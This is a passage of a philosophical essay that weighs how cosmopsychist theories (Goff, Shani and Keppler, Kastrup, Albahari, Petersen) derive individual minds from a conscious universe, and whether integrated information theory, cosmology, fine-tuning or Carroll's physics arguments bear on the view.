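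Goff responds by proposing that laws of nature produce new subjects, which then take over experiences that the universe already had. He imagines a witch who gets headaches and immediately passes each one to someone walking by. The passer-by feels the very same pain the witch had, not a new one like it. Similarly, on this account, part of the universe's experience becomes yours when you come into existence as a subject, and goes back to the universe when you stop being one, perhaps at death.

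This is meant to explain why brains obey the same physical laws as rocks. Goff holds that the fields physicists describe are forms of experience, and that they have the same effects no matter whose experience it is.

Brains and tables differ because of the law that determines where subjects appear. Goff leaves the details of this law to neuroscience, but gives an example based on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a quantity called Φ, a measure of how much information a system integrates. In his example, a part of the universe is a subject if and only if:

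- it has more Φ than any of its own parts, and
- it has more Φ than any larger thing that it is part of.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person's cerebral cortex has a Φ of 50, each of its neurons has 2, and the whole body has 30. If nothing else scores higher, the cortex is a subject, while the neurons and the body aren't. Suppose also that a table has a Φ of 0.1 and each of its molecules has 0.5. The table isn't a subject, but its molecules may be.

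A reviewer raised a similar problem about protons. If protons count as subjects, they might take over all of the universe's experience. Goff replies that the universe would keep the experience in the regions between them. This leaves a strange cosmic subject, confined to the gaps between other minds, and brings back the conscious particles that many cosmopsychists had hoped to avoid.

The original theory doesn't allow one conscious thing to be part of another, so Goff has to make an exception for the universe. He points out that no observation could distinguish his version from the original, but this also means that no observation could support the exception.

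Another law has to limit how much of the experience a person receives, because nobody is aware of all the particles moving in their own head. Goff gives the example of someone who sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead. After a partial transfer, this person might see only the lake, and someone else might see the trees and birds. Similarly, you would receive only the aspects of the experience in your head that match the coarse patterns of information neuroscientists associate with consciousness.

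The thinning law could explain the structure of your experience, but it may not explain its qualities. Panpsychists usually hold that structure doesn't determine quality. If they are right, a pattern in the universe's experience could have exactly the same structure as your visual experience of a sunset without including any experience of red. Goff must therefore also assume that the universe's experience has the right qualities in the right places.

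Goff starts with the universe rather than with particles because he thinks that if you simply inherited the experiences of many particles, you would have a heap of "pinpricks" with no structure. Their arrangement in space wouldn't help. If the brain states behind a pain, an itch, a buzzing sound and three other experiences happened to form a circle, you wouldn't experience a circle. According to Goff, the universe's experience already has a rich structure that includes the relations between things, so a thinned-out version can include some of them too. This is an advantage over the micropsychist account, provided that the universe *experiences* those relations and doesn't merely contain them.

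The hybrid view deals well with privacy. Once a headache is yours, the universe no longer has it, so the universe doesn't contradict itself when people disagree. Miller's contradiction doesn't arise either, because your three experiences are no longer among the universe's hundred.

The explanatory gap closes too, but only because the laws are part of the explanation, as they are for a dualist.

A more serious difficulty is that the fields would behave exactly the same if your experiences had remained the universe's instead of becoming yours. Your body would still say "I am a separate person" even if no separate person had appeared. In reply to a related worry, Goff says that on some views experiences can't exist without a subject, so subjects share in causing whatever their experiences cause. But this gives a causal role only to *whoever* has the experience, and your body would behave the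 same whether that was you or the universe.

It is also unclear how to count subjects. Suppose half the atoms in a conscious system come to form one new subject and the other half form another. Goff considers whether the old subject continues as one of the two or ceases to exist, and suspects there may be no principled way to decide. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) argues that the number of subjects needn't always be a determinate whole number. If this is right, it may be a mistake to look for laws that specify precisely when a new subject exists.

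### Filtering a cosmic field

According to Kastrup's summary of Shani's 2015 account, your perspective has two sources. Your capacity to feel anything at all and your basic sense of being a self come from the cosmic mind as a whole. The specific character of your perspective comes from local activity within that mind. Shani rejects the assumption that your experience was ever part of the cosmic mind's, and therefore says that the cosmic perspective grounds yours only in part.

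Shani compared the simplest subjects to whirlpools in an ocean, where experience becomes more intense and more narrowly focused. These subjects are the size of particles and combine to form people. Kastrup finds this roundabout, because Shani first has to break the cosmic mind into tiny subjects and then build people out of them. He also doubts that a narrow focus would separate one mind from another, since a reader concentrating on one word can still see the rest of the page.

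Shani and Keppler add a physical mechanism in *Beyond Combination*. They use stochastic electrodynamics, a nonstandard approach to quantum physics in which a random electromagnetic field fills all of space and gives matter its quantum behaviour. They propose that this field carries every possible shade of experience. When the field is undisturbed, its frequencies are uncorrelated and it contains particular experiences only as possibilities. When a physical system settles into a stable rhythm with the field, certain frequencies become correlated, and the system has the experience that goes with that combination. On this account, a conscious creature acts as a filter, selecting particular experiences from the full range the field carries.

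On Shani and Keppler's account, a table has no experience as a whole, because the field doesn't couple the parts of an ordinary, non-quantum object in this way, although the table's atoms and molecules probably have very simple experiences. For a brain to be conscious, groups of its cells must be coupled through the field and shielded from disruption by heat. They cite neuroscientists' studies of coherent brain activity as evidence. But neurons can fire in step without help from a cosmic field, so coordinated firing is weak evidence for this mechanism. A superconductor, in which electrons behave coherently over long distances, also seems to meet their condition for consciousness more clearly than a brain does.

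On this account the cosmic mind is a formless awareness without a point of view, so it doesn't have your headache as an experience of its own. Shani and Keppler add that no two creatures filter the field in exactly the same way, so no two have exactly the same experience. But that difference isn't what makes experiences private, because two people could have headaches that felt alike and each would still feel only their own.

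The account doesn't explain how a possible experience becomes an actual one. For example, if nobody feels a toothache until certain frequencies lock together, it doesn't explain why anybody feels it then. Physicalists face much the same question about neurons.

Shani has since argued that cosmopsychists should give up Schaffer's picture of a whole that always has parts. He prefers "generative monism", on which the cosmic mind is at first undifferentiated and then produces everything else from within itself, as an animal's organs grow from a fertilised egg. He finds support in cosmology, since the forces and particles of today's universe emerged from a much more uniform early state. He thinks micropsychism is incoherent because small subjects would have to make up a larger one and also survive as subjects within it. He thinks cosmopsychists can avoid this problem because a cosmic mind that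 can exist before any lesser subjects doesn't consist of them.

This removes one source of contradiction, but it doesn't explain how an undivided mind becomes limited. Shani thinks philosophers mainly need to show that the process is coherent, because they can rarely supply a detailed mechanism. He draws on the Indian philosopher Aurobindo, who described a cosmic consciousness so absorbed in local conditions that it forgets its own nature. Kastrup's objection about concentration seems to apply here too. Growth is also a causal process that can produce new things. If the cosmic mind generates your mind in that way, your mind may be an addition to it, and the view would no longer be constitutive.

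### One mind with many alters

Kastrup proposes that individual minds derive from cosmic consciousness through dissociation, which he thinks psychiatrists already recognise as a process that divides minds. In dissociation, some of a person's thoughts, feelings or memories lose their normal connection with the rest. In a severe form, dissociative identity disorder, a person seems to have several centres of awareness, which psychiatrists call alters. In Kastrup's view, every person is an alter of cosmic consciousness.

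On Kastrup's view, only cosmic consciousness is basic, and experiences are its activity, as a dance is a dancer in motion. He represents the contents of this consciousness as points, with an arrow wherever one content can evoke another. A smell might evoke a memory, for example, which might evoke a thought. Normally, you can get from any point to any other by following the arrows. If all the arrows between one group of points and the rest disappear, that group becomes an alter, or individual mind. On this account, you can't read your neighbour's thoughts because no arrows lead from your group to theirs.

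Contents on opposite sides of a boundary can still affect each other, and Kastrup thinks perception is this interaction. The things we perceive needn't resemble the cosmic thoughts behind them, just as a blue rectangle on a computer screen doesn't resemble the file it stands for.

A lack of evocation between experiences may not be enough to explain privacy. In Miller's example, the bagel and the radio are experienced together even if neither experience evokes the other. If the boundary between alters is only a lack of evocation, a cosmic subject could still feel your headache together with everything else, and Miller's problem returns. If the boundary also prevents anyone from having the experiences together, cosmic consciousness looks like the scattered subject that Miller rejected.

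In *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, Kastrup (2020) claims we know from experience that a subject can decompose, because in dissociation one mind believes itself to be many. The belief is an illusion, but he thinks it is exactly the illusion we need to explain why people believe they are separate. This doesn't remove the difficulty. You can't feel your neighbour's toothache, however firmly you believe the two of you are one, so something about the separation seems real.

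*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) treats how individual minds derive from a cosmic mind as an open question. In a comparison of theories, it names the "dissociation problem" as the key challenge for the view that matter is an appearance in a universal consciousness.

### What the clinical cases show

The most striking case that Kastrup cites is a German woman whom Strasburger and Waldvogel described in a 2015 report. Some of her alters said they were blind, and others could see. Her doctors recorded her brain's electrical activity with an EEG. When a blind alter was in control, the activity normally associated with sight was missing even though her eyes were open. It returned when a sighted alter took over.

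In a 2014 study, Schlumpf and colleagues scanned the brains of patients with dissociative identity disorder and of actors simulating it, and found clear differences between the two groups' scans. Kastrup doesn't say how many people were in either group.

Neither study shows that two alters can be conscious at once. As evidence that they can, Kastrup cites Morton Prince's study of a patient called "Miss Beauchamp". One of her alters reportedly stayed active even when it wasn't interacting with the world. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters that compete for control of the body and interfere in each other's lives.

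The brain scans are some evidence that the patients weren't doing what the actors did. The EEG report suggests that dissociation can affect something as basic as sight, though it concerns only one person. But that person's case isn't a good model for the division of a cosmic mind, because the brain activity associated with sight was missing, so perhaps nobody was seeing anything at the time. Kastrup needs cases in which an experience continues even though an alter can't access it, as your neighbour's headache continues whether or not you know about it.

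Miss Beauchamp might be such a case. However, observers have to infer a second stream of awareness from what a patient says and does, and some of this behaviour might come from unconscious processes. Alters that deliberately interfere in each other's lives also seem to know a lot about each other, so the boundaries between them may be less complete than those between people.

Even a clear case of two subjects in one patient would involve a living brain, and changes in the patient's mind would go along with changes in that brain, as physicalists expect. Such a case would help cosmopsychists answer the charge that a subject can't possibly divide, but it couldn't show that there are minds without brains, that such a mind could dissociate, or what might cause the universe to dissociate. Many clinicians trace the disorder to childhood trauma, and the universe has no obvious equivalent.

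### Where one organism stops

Kastrup's answer to the question about tables is that every living organism is an alter, and that metabolism is what an alter looks like from outside.

One of his arguments is that we choose where lifeless objects begin and end. If spark plugs are part of a car because it can't run without them, we could say the same about the fuel, the air and the road. We have no such choice about our own bodies, because we feel what touches our skin but not what touches the wall, and we can move an arm, but not a chair, just by intending to.

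Kastrup also appeals to John von Neumann's idea that lifeless systems merely become entangled with one another, whereas a conscious observer can bring about a definite result. But collapse theories, Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation have no special role for conscious observers.

The argument about bodies is better, but sensation and intention don't have the same boundary as metabolism. People can't feel most of what their livers do, and someone with a severe spinal injury may have no feeling or control in legs that are still alive. Kastrup answers that there may be experiences connected with the liver, or even a big toe, that the person can't report. This is possible, but then what people can feel and control is no longer the test of where an alter ends.

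Metabolism also seems to mark off too many minds. Kastrup thinks that even amoebae have an inner life, but a white blood cell also metabolises and moves much as an amoeba does. By the same reasoning, a human body might contain billions of alters. Kastrup could say that a blood cell doesn't count as an alter because it belongs to a larger organism, but then metabolism alone doesn't determine the boundaries between minds.

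### Starting without one subject to divide

Albahari tries to avoid the decombination problem by denying that the basic consciousness is a subject. In *Perennial Idealism*, Albahari (2019) lists decombination with the hard problem and the combination problem as well-known "cracks" in rival theories. Albahari starts from a universal consciousness that is "not structured by subject or object" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Albahari's Perennial Idealism*), meaning that it isn't anybody's awareness of anything. On this view, each person's consciousness is fundamentally this universal one, and the sense of being a separate self is an illusion.

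Without a cosmic subject, there is no cosmic point of view for individual ones to fit inside, so Miller's contradiction can't arise. But Albahari then has to explain how points of view arise at all. Wager discusses the worry that they would be strongly emergent, meaning that nothing in the universal consciousness accounts for them, and concludes that Albahari's view seems to face problems as great as those it avoids. In *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?*, Albahari accepts that one of the most serious challenges is to defend the idea that such a consciousness grounds the world, and replies to several objections.

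Treating the self as an illusion also doesn't seem to explain privacy. Albahari thinks people can lose the illusion through meditation, but if two people did so, presumably neither would begin to feel the other's toothache. The universal consciousness by itself doesn't explain why the illusion occurs where there are brains and not where there are tables, since that consciousness underlies both.

In *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism*, Petersen (2021) keeps a cosmic subject but changes the account of what a subject is. Petersen thinks a subject has three components, one of which is its substance. On this view, there is only one substance, which belongs to both the "absolute subject" and every individual subject. An individual subject can therefore share its substance with the absolute subject without its whole mind being part of the absolute subject's mind.

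Sharing a substance doesn't explain separateness, however. Two waves can be movements of the same sea, but the water alone doesn't explain why there are two. Whatever separates one person from another must come from the other two components. Those components must also explain why a table isn't a subject, even though it presumably depends on the same substance. If the two components don't derive from the absolute subject, it doesn't fully explain human minds.

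More recently, Marshall has suggested that there may be many cosmic subjects. Marshall interprets this idea using a modified version of Leibniz's theory of monads, which are simple, mind-like things that each reflect the whole universe. Cosmopsychists who accept this may not have to derive many subjects from one. But their theory would be less parsimonious than one with a single fundamental subject, and they would still have to explain why each person experiences so little of the universe.

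### What each account takes as brute

Goff's hybrid view is the most explicit about what it leaves unexplained, because its brute facts are laws of nature. In the other accounts, the unexplained step is often part of the description of the cosmic mind, so it is easier to overlook.

| Account | Brute or unexplained | Why brains and not tables? | Does the cosmic mind feel your headache? |
|---|---|---|---|
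| Nagasawa and Wager | How other minds derive from the cosmic one | The blueprint doesn't cover this | Left open |
| Goff's aspect view | Why some aspects of the universe are subjects | Unclear, since tables are aspects too | Yes |
| Goff's hybrid view | Laws about where subjects appear and which experiences they take over | One of those laws, with details from neuroscience | Not while it is yours |
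| Shani | How the cosmic mind limits itself, and how possible experience becomes actual | Brains resonate with a cosmic field, if the physics is right | No |
| Kastrup | Why cosmic consciousness dissociates | Organisms metabolise, but so do their cells | Unclear |
| Petersen | What distinguishes subjects that share one substance | The shared substance doesn't explain it | It need not |
| Albahari | How points of view arise in a consciousness that has none | Universal consciousness alone doesn't explain it | There is no cosmic subject to feel it |

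## Whether any evidence bears on a conscious universe

An observation supports the view that the universe is conscious only if that view makes the observation more likely than rival views do. Cosmopsychists rely mostly on the fact that people have experiences, but micropsychists, dualists and many physicalists say they can account for these too. Further evidence might come from whether the universe meets the physical conditions a mind needs, or from signs of what a conscious universe has done.

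### Experience without thought

Goff previously held that the universe has experience but no thought. In a 2018 interview with Noozhawk, he called its consciousness "probably just a kind of mess".

A messy consciousness need not be simple. On constitutive cosmopsychism, the universe's experience has to account for every human and animal experience, as well as whatever experience goes with stars and empty space. But it would lack organisation, and nothing in it would count as remembering, drawing a conclusion or making a plan.

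As far as anyone could tell from outside, such a universe would behave like an unconscious one. It has no thoughts to act on, and nobody could ask it about its experience. In Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that panpsychism makes no predictions and that there is no foreseeable way to test it. He considers it legitimate metaphysics, but not science. In the same collection, Goff says panpsychism's main attraction is that it accounts for the reality of consciousness, not for observational data.

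This is a fair defence of looking for a theory that makes room for experience. It doesn't help much in choosing between such theories, or in filling in the details of cosmopsychism. If one cosmopsychist thought that the space between galaxies felt pleasant and another thought it felt painful, neither could point to anything in favour of their view.

The claim could still be tested indirectly. If scientists established which physical systems are conscious, we could ask whether the universe is one of them.

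### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Goff borrowed from for his hybrid view, gives a definite answer. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. In outline, its measure of integration works like this:

1. Treat a system as a set of units, and find out by intervening on them how likely each state is to lead to each next state.
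2. Pick some of the units as a candidate, and hold everything outside it fixed.
3. Calculate how strongly the candidate's present state points to one particular previous state and one particular next state of its own units.
4. Cut the connections between parts of the candidate and calculate how much of this power disappears. Do this for every way of cutting it, and find the cut that makes the least difference.

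The loss from that cut is the system's integrated information, φₛ. (Comparisons between cuts also adjust for their size.)

For next states, the formula in step 3 is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of the next state given the present one and q is its probability by chance. Two switches that can each be on or off have four joint states, each with a ¼ probability by chance. If the present state makes one next state certain, the result is 1 × log₂(4) = 2. If it makes that state 50% likely, the result is ½ × log₂(2) = ½.

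Suppose instead that each switch copies its own previous state. The pair still scores 2 in step 3, but cutting the connection between the switches changes nothing, so φₛ is 0 and they are two separate systems. If each switch copies the other, every cut changes something and φₛ is above 0.

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φₛ above 0. Under IIT's "exclusion postulate", the set with the highest value is conscious and no set that overlaps it is. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, a, B and C. Unit a has a φₛ of 0.06 by itself, a and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. So a and B together are conscious, but the larger system that contains them is not.

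Your brain, or the relevant part of it, is part of the universe, so the two overlap and, by the exclusion rule, can't both be conscious. You are conscious, so the universe isn't. This argument doesn't require measuring φₛ for either. Tononi and Boly (2025) accept this consequence in *Integrated Information Theory*, writing that the universe "condenses" into conscious entities that don't overlap, and that planets and stars probably exist only from the point of view of something else.

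The rule doesn't favour small systems as such, because a whole can have a higher φₛ than any of its parts. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of switches, each of which turns on when an odd number of switches among itself and its next two neighbours are on. Mayeux proves that if the ring has at least eight switches, and their number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φₛ above 4 and every smaller set has a φₛ below 4. But this doesn't help a cosmopsychist, because if the universe were like the ring, nothing smaller than the universe would be conscious.

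The universe also seems unlikely to have the highest φₛ. Albantakis and colleagues point out that φₛ is very sensitive to "fault lines", places where parts interact only weakly. Cutting the connections between our galaxy and one a billion light-years away would make almost no difference to what either does next.

### How a cosmopsychist can answer

The obvious answer is to reject the exclusion rule. Tononi and Boly defend it by pointing out that every experience has a border. Your visual field, for example, includes its left and right sides but not what is behind your head. This shows that your experience stops somewhere, but it doesn't rule out a larger subject that has your experience together with others, a possibility Miller's account of unity leaves open.

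The rule also makes your consciousness depend on your surroundings. In the three-unit example, suppose a change in how C responds to the others raised the value for the three units together to 0.20. Units a and B would then stop being a conscious system, even if nothing between them had changed. This fits badly with the idea that experience is intrinsic. But the objection carries less weight coming from constitutive cosmopsychists, because their view also makes your pain depend on far more than you.

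Russellian monists would have to alter IIT anyway. Albantakis and colleagues describe a system entirely by its transition probabilities and say that intrinsic properties add nothing further. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, concludes that the two theories are incompatible as they stand, and suggests modifying the exclusion postulate as one of two possible solutions. A cosmopsychist would need a modification that lets one conscious system contain another.

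There are also reasons to doubt IIT as a whole. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. University of Oslo's *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT)*, the summary of a talk about this dispute, answers that part of the theory is philosophy, as it must be in any theory of consciousness. But it calls the exclusion postulate especially controversial. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in the Nautilus collection, praises IIT for making precise predictions that philosophical panpsychism never could. Birch, however, in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV*, doesn't expect evidence from neuroscience to settle the metaphysical disagreements between rival groups of scientists.

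φₛ is also hard to calculate. According to Mayeux, exact evaluation has been practical only for systems of up to about a dozen units, so nobody has worked out φₛ for a brain. IIT measures the *amount* of consciousness by a separate quantity, Φ, and Mayeux also finds that Φ is at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40 switches that are all on. Tononi and Boly expect enormous values for brains as well, so this doesn't make the ring more conscious than a person. Still, many people would count it against the theory that such a simple device could have any significant experience.

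IIT is therefore a problem for cosmopsychists only to the extent that they have reason to believe it, and the part that rules out a conscious universe is among the least secure. A different theory of consciousness might not rule one out, though theories that say experience requires something like a brain would.

### Regions that light has not connected

The weak connections between galaxies raise a problem for cosmopsychism that doesn't depend on IIT. The parts of a human brain exchange signals within a fraction of a second, and when surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between its two halves, the patient sometimes responds as though each half had its own information. This suggests that a unified mind needs parts that can communicate with each other, and large parts of the universe can't.

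The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Because space expanded while light travelled through it, the most distant matter whose light could have reached us is now about 46 billion light-years away. Consider two galaxies in opposite directions from us, each now 30 billion light-years away. We can receive old light from both, but they are 60 billion light-years apart, so no light from either has reached the other. Many cosmologists think the universe went through an extremely rapid early expansion, called inflation. If so, the matter in these two regions may have been in contact before inflation, but it has had no contact since.

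Most of this separation is permanent. Because the expansion is speeding up, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away. About 95% of the observable universe's volume lies beyond that distance. The whole universe may be much larger than the part we can observe.

In IIT, two regions that can't affect each other are like the switches that copy only themselves. Cutting between them loses nothing, so a system that includes both has a φₛ of 0.

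Goff's interviewer at Noozhawk raised a version of this problem, asking whether the light-speed limit would make the universe's moments of experience very slow. Goff replied that the question arises only for someone who thinks of big things as built from little ones. On cosmopsychism, the universe is conscious as a single whole from the start, so its parts don't need to exchange signals to make it conscious.

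This is consistent and follows from taking the whole as fundamental. But it makes the unity of the cosmic mind quite unlike that of the only minds we know about. A cosmopsychist who sets aside what unifies brains has less reason to use brains as a guide to the universe.

It is also unclear what the universe would experience *at one time*. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now. If two people pass each other, each walking at 1.5 metres per second, one directly towards the Andromeda galaxy and the other directly away from it, their "nows" in Andromeda differ by about nine days. Cosmologists have a convenient standard time, based on the frame in which the universe looks roughly the same in all directions. A cosmopsychist could say that the cosmic mind's experience follows this time, or that it isn't in time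 at all, but no observation supports either view.

Entanglement can't carry messages between distant regions, so it doesn't obviously supply the missing unity, even if the whole universe shares one entangled state, as Schaffer argues. Suppose that the two electrons of a singlet pair, A and B, are in regions that can no longer exchange light. They still have a joint state that their separate states don't fix. But B has an even chance of being found spin up or spin down whether or not someone measures A, so nobody near B can use it to find out anything that has happened near A. The correlation shows up only when someone compares the two results, which requires an ordinary signal. In collapse theories and Bohmian mechanics, measuring one electron may influence the other faster than light, but this influence can't carry a message either.

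Entanglement can make two distant regions parts of one physical state without letting them exchange information. That seems unlikely to be enough for a shared experience. If Schaffer is right, the particles in your brain are entangled, at least indirectly, with those in your neighbour's, yet you don't feel your neighbour's headache. A cosmopsychist can say that the universe feels what both of you feel, but entanglement is not independent evidence of this.

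### A universe that responds to value

A conscious universe would be easier to detect if its actions had observable effects. Goff (2018), in *Did the universe design itself?*, proposes that we can see such effects in the constants of physics.

One of Goff's examples, from the astronomer Martin Rees, is the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists can express it as the fraction of mass that turns into energy when hydrogen fuses into helium, which is 0.007. If the value had been 0.006 or less, hydrogen would have been the only element, and if it had been 0.008 or more, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. In either case, Goff says, there would have been no complex chemistry and so no life. Goff also cites the physicist Lee Smolin, who took all such constants and starting conditions into account and estimated the chance of a universe with laws like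 ours permitting life at 1 in 10²²⁹.

Improbability alone doesn't call for an explanation. Any exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach is improbable, but we look for an explanation only if the pebbles spell a word. Goff thinks 0.007 is special because life, especially intelligent life, is objectively valuable. If having exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons required a force of 0.009, nobody would feel that the 0.009 needed explaining. So the argument requires life to have value that doesn't depend on what people care about. Someone who thinks life matters only to living things can therefore reject the argument.

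Goff considers three other responses:

- **Chance.** The constants might simply have the values they have. Goff finds the coincidence too great to accept. However, it is hard to say what the probability of a constant is when we have only one universe to examine, and Goff acknowledges that there are concerns about how to make sense of these figures.
- **Many universes.** If there are enough universes with different constants, it is no surprise that some permit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Goff objects to the huge number of unobservable universes. He also argues that in the most popular versions, most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", which form briefly by accident in a disordered universe, so it would be astonishing that we see a large and orderly one.
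- **A designer.** An all-powerful and perfectly good God would have a reason to create life. But Goff thinks that such a God would not have used natural selection, with all the suffering it involves, and that a supernatural being is an extra kind of thing to believe in.

Goff's alternative is "agentive cosmopsychism", the view that the universe is an agent that can recognise reasons and act on them. In his account, the general form of the laws was already settled during the Planck epoch, the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which current physics can't describe well, but some of the numbers in them were not. The universe chose numbers that would permit life because life is valuable. To do this it had to know what would happen billions of years later, so Goff adds a basic disposition to represent the complete consequences of every available choice. He admits that this makes the theory less parsimonious,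 but thinks it is a smaller addition than a vast number of extra universes.

Goff identifies the fine-tuner with the universal wave function in a 2023 book, quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024). This is surprising, because he has suggested elsewhere that panpsychists might do better to treat the wave function as a law.

This hypothesis makes life more likely than chance does, so the constants are some evidence for it. But they are no evidence for a universe whose experience is a mess, because, as the biologist Jerry Coyne objects in *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), a mess couldn't fine-tune anything. Goff agrees that a non-rational universe that happened to favour life would be as great a fluke as the constants. A cosmopsychist who uses this evidence therefore has to accept a much stronger claim about the universe's mind,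 and Coyne thinks the result is just a less powerful God.

Suffering is also a problem for the view that the universe has such a mind. Goff answers that the universe has limited power. It could choose only among the options that the laws of physics left open, and may have made things as good as it could. This accounts for suffering better than the hypothesis of an all-powerful God does. But the limits seem to be chosen to fit the facts they are meant to explain. The early universe had unusually low entropy (roughly, it was highly ordered), and life depends on this. If the universe could have arranged its matter freely, it could presumably have prevented a great deal of suffering. So Goff proposes that it could choose the level of entropy but not the arrangement that produced it, a limit nobody would have predicted in advance.

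Goff also uses simplicity selectively. He argues that the universe's ability to recognise reasons is probably flawless, because a flawless ability is simpler than one with an arbitrary defect. By the same reasoning, unlimited power is simpler than limited power, as the theist Richard Swinburne argues. Goff accepts this but thinks that the existence of evil outweighs this simplicity. That is sensible, but evil is equally good evidence against a universe with flawless judgement and considerable freedom to act.

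A conscious universe may itself need fine-tuning. *Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* argues that Goff's hypothesis fails because it can't explain why the universe has the precise features it needs to fine-tune itself. The universe must be able to recognise value, foresee the consequences of its choices and adjust the right numbers. Theists face a similar question about God, though they often answer that God exists necessarily.

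Finally, even if the constants show a purpose, it needn't belong to a mind. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Why the Purpose of the Universe*, Goff himself suggests that laws of nature might have purposes built into them and push the universe towards life without anyone intending it. Such laws would explain the constants without adding any experience, so fine-tuning supports a conscious universe only if there is some reason to prefer a mind to a law as the explanation.

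### Carroll's dilemma

The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that adding consciousness to the basic features of the world either changes what physics predicts or does nothing to explain how anything behaves.

Carroll argues in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* that we already know the laws that govern the matter in brains. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, combine the Standard Model of particle physics with the theory of weak gravity. Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electron volts of energy, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts. For the theory to fail in brains, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of over a billion, or the whole framework would have to break down there.

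If consciousness changes what happens, perhaps by altering the charge of an electron inside a brain, then someone has to say how much the charge changes and whether energy is still conserved. Carroll also considers electrons that can be either "happy" or "sad". Physicists calculate how electrons scatter by adding up contributions from every state an electron can be in. Extra mental states would change the totals, but the calculations already match experiments without them. If all electrons were equally happy, there would be no such conflict, but their happiness would have no effect.

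Goff's agent partly avoids this problem, because Carroll doesn't claim the Core Theory covers the Big Bang. The agent's later behaviour is harder to defend. Goff holds that the universe's choices determine everything that happens, within the limits of physics. Suppose physics leaves open whether a radioactive atom in someone's body will decay in the next minute and cause cancer. A universe that responds to value should usually prevent this, so such atoms would decay less often in people than in rocks. If they decay equally often, the universe's preferences seem to make no difference here. And if physics leaves only one outcome open, the universe has no choice to make. Goff could limit the universe's powers further, but then fine-tuning would be the only evidence that it ever chose anything.

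The other possibility is that consciousness leaves physics unchanged. Carroll asks us to imagine a world with the same physics and no experience. People there would cry at funerals and cheer for their teams, and a copy of Goff would write the same books about consciousness. Carroll objects that if experience makes no difference to how people behave, it isn't what we normally mean by consciousness.

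Russellian monists reply that this misdescribes their view. They hold that experience is the intrinsic nature of physical causes, so it doesn't interfere with them from outside. Goff accepts that states of his brain can fully explain why he typed his paper, but says that his conscious thoughts are among the properties of those states. Conscience and Consciousness' *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021) reports that Carroll conceded part of this after a debate, agreeing that if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies Goff's behaviour as a computer's hardware underlies what the computer does.

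This is a good answer to the charge that experience would do nothing, if Howell's objection about the causal role of quiddities can be met. A computer does nothing without its hardware, but the same program can run on very different machines, and someone who sees only the output can't tell which kind produced it. Similarly, if something non-experiential had the same structure and the same effects, people would behave the same way and say the same things about their feelings.

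Russellian monists can reply that people don't learn about their own experiences by watching their own behavior. Carroll thinks that introspection is unreliable because people without experience would report the same thing. That doesn't quite follow. A dreamer may insist that they are awake, but this doesn't show that you can't know you are awake now. Still, it is awkward for a theory if its main evidence has no distinctive effect on what its defenders say.

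The reply is much less useful when applied to the universe. You may be directly aware of your own headache, but nobody, except perhaps some mystics, claims to be directly aware of what the universe feels. Other people at least talk and behave as you do when you are in pain, whereas the space between galaxies does not. If the Russellian monist is right about how experience fits into physics, no measurement of that space could distinguish a conscious universe from one with some other intrinsic nature.
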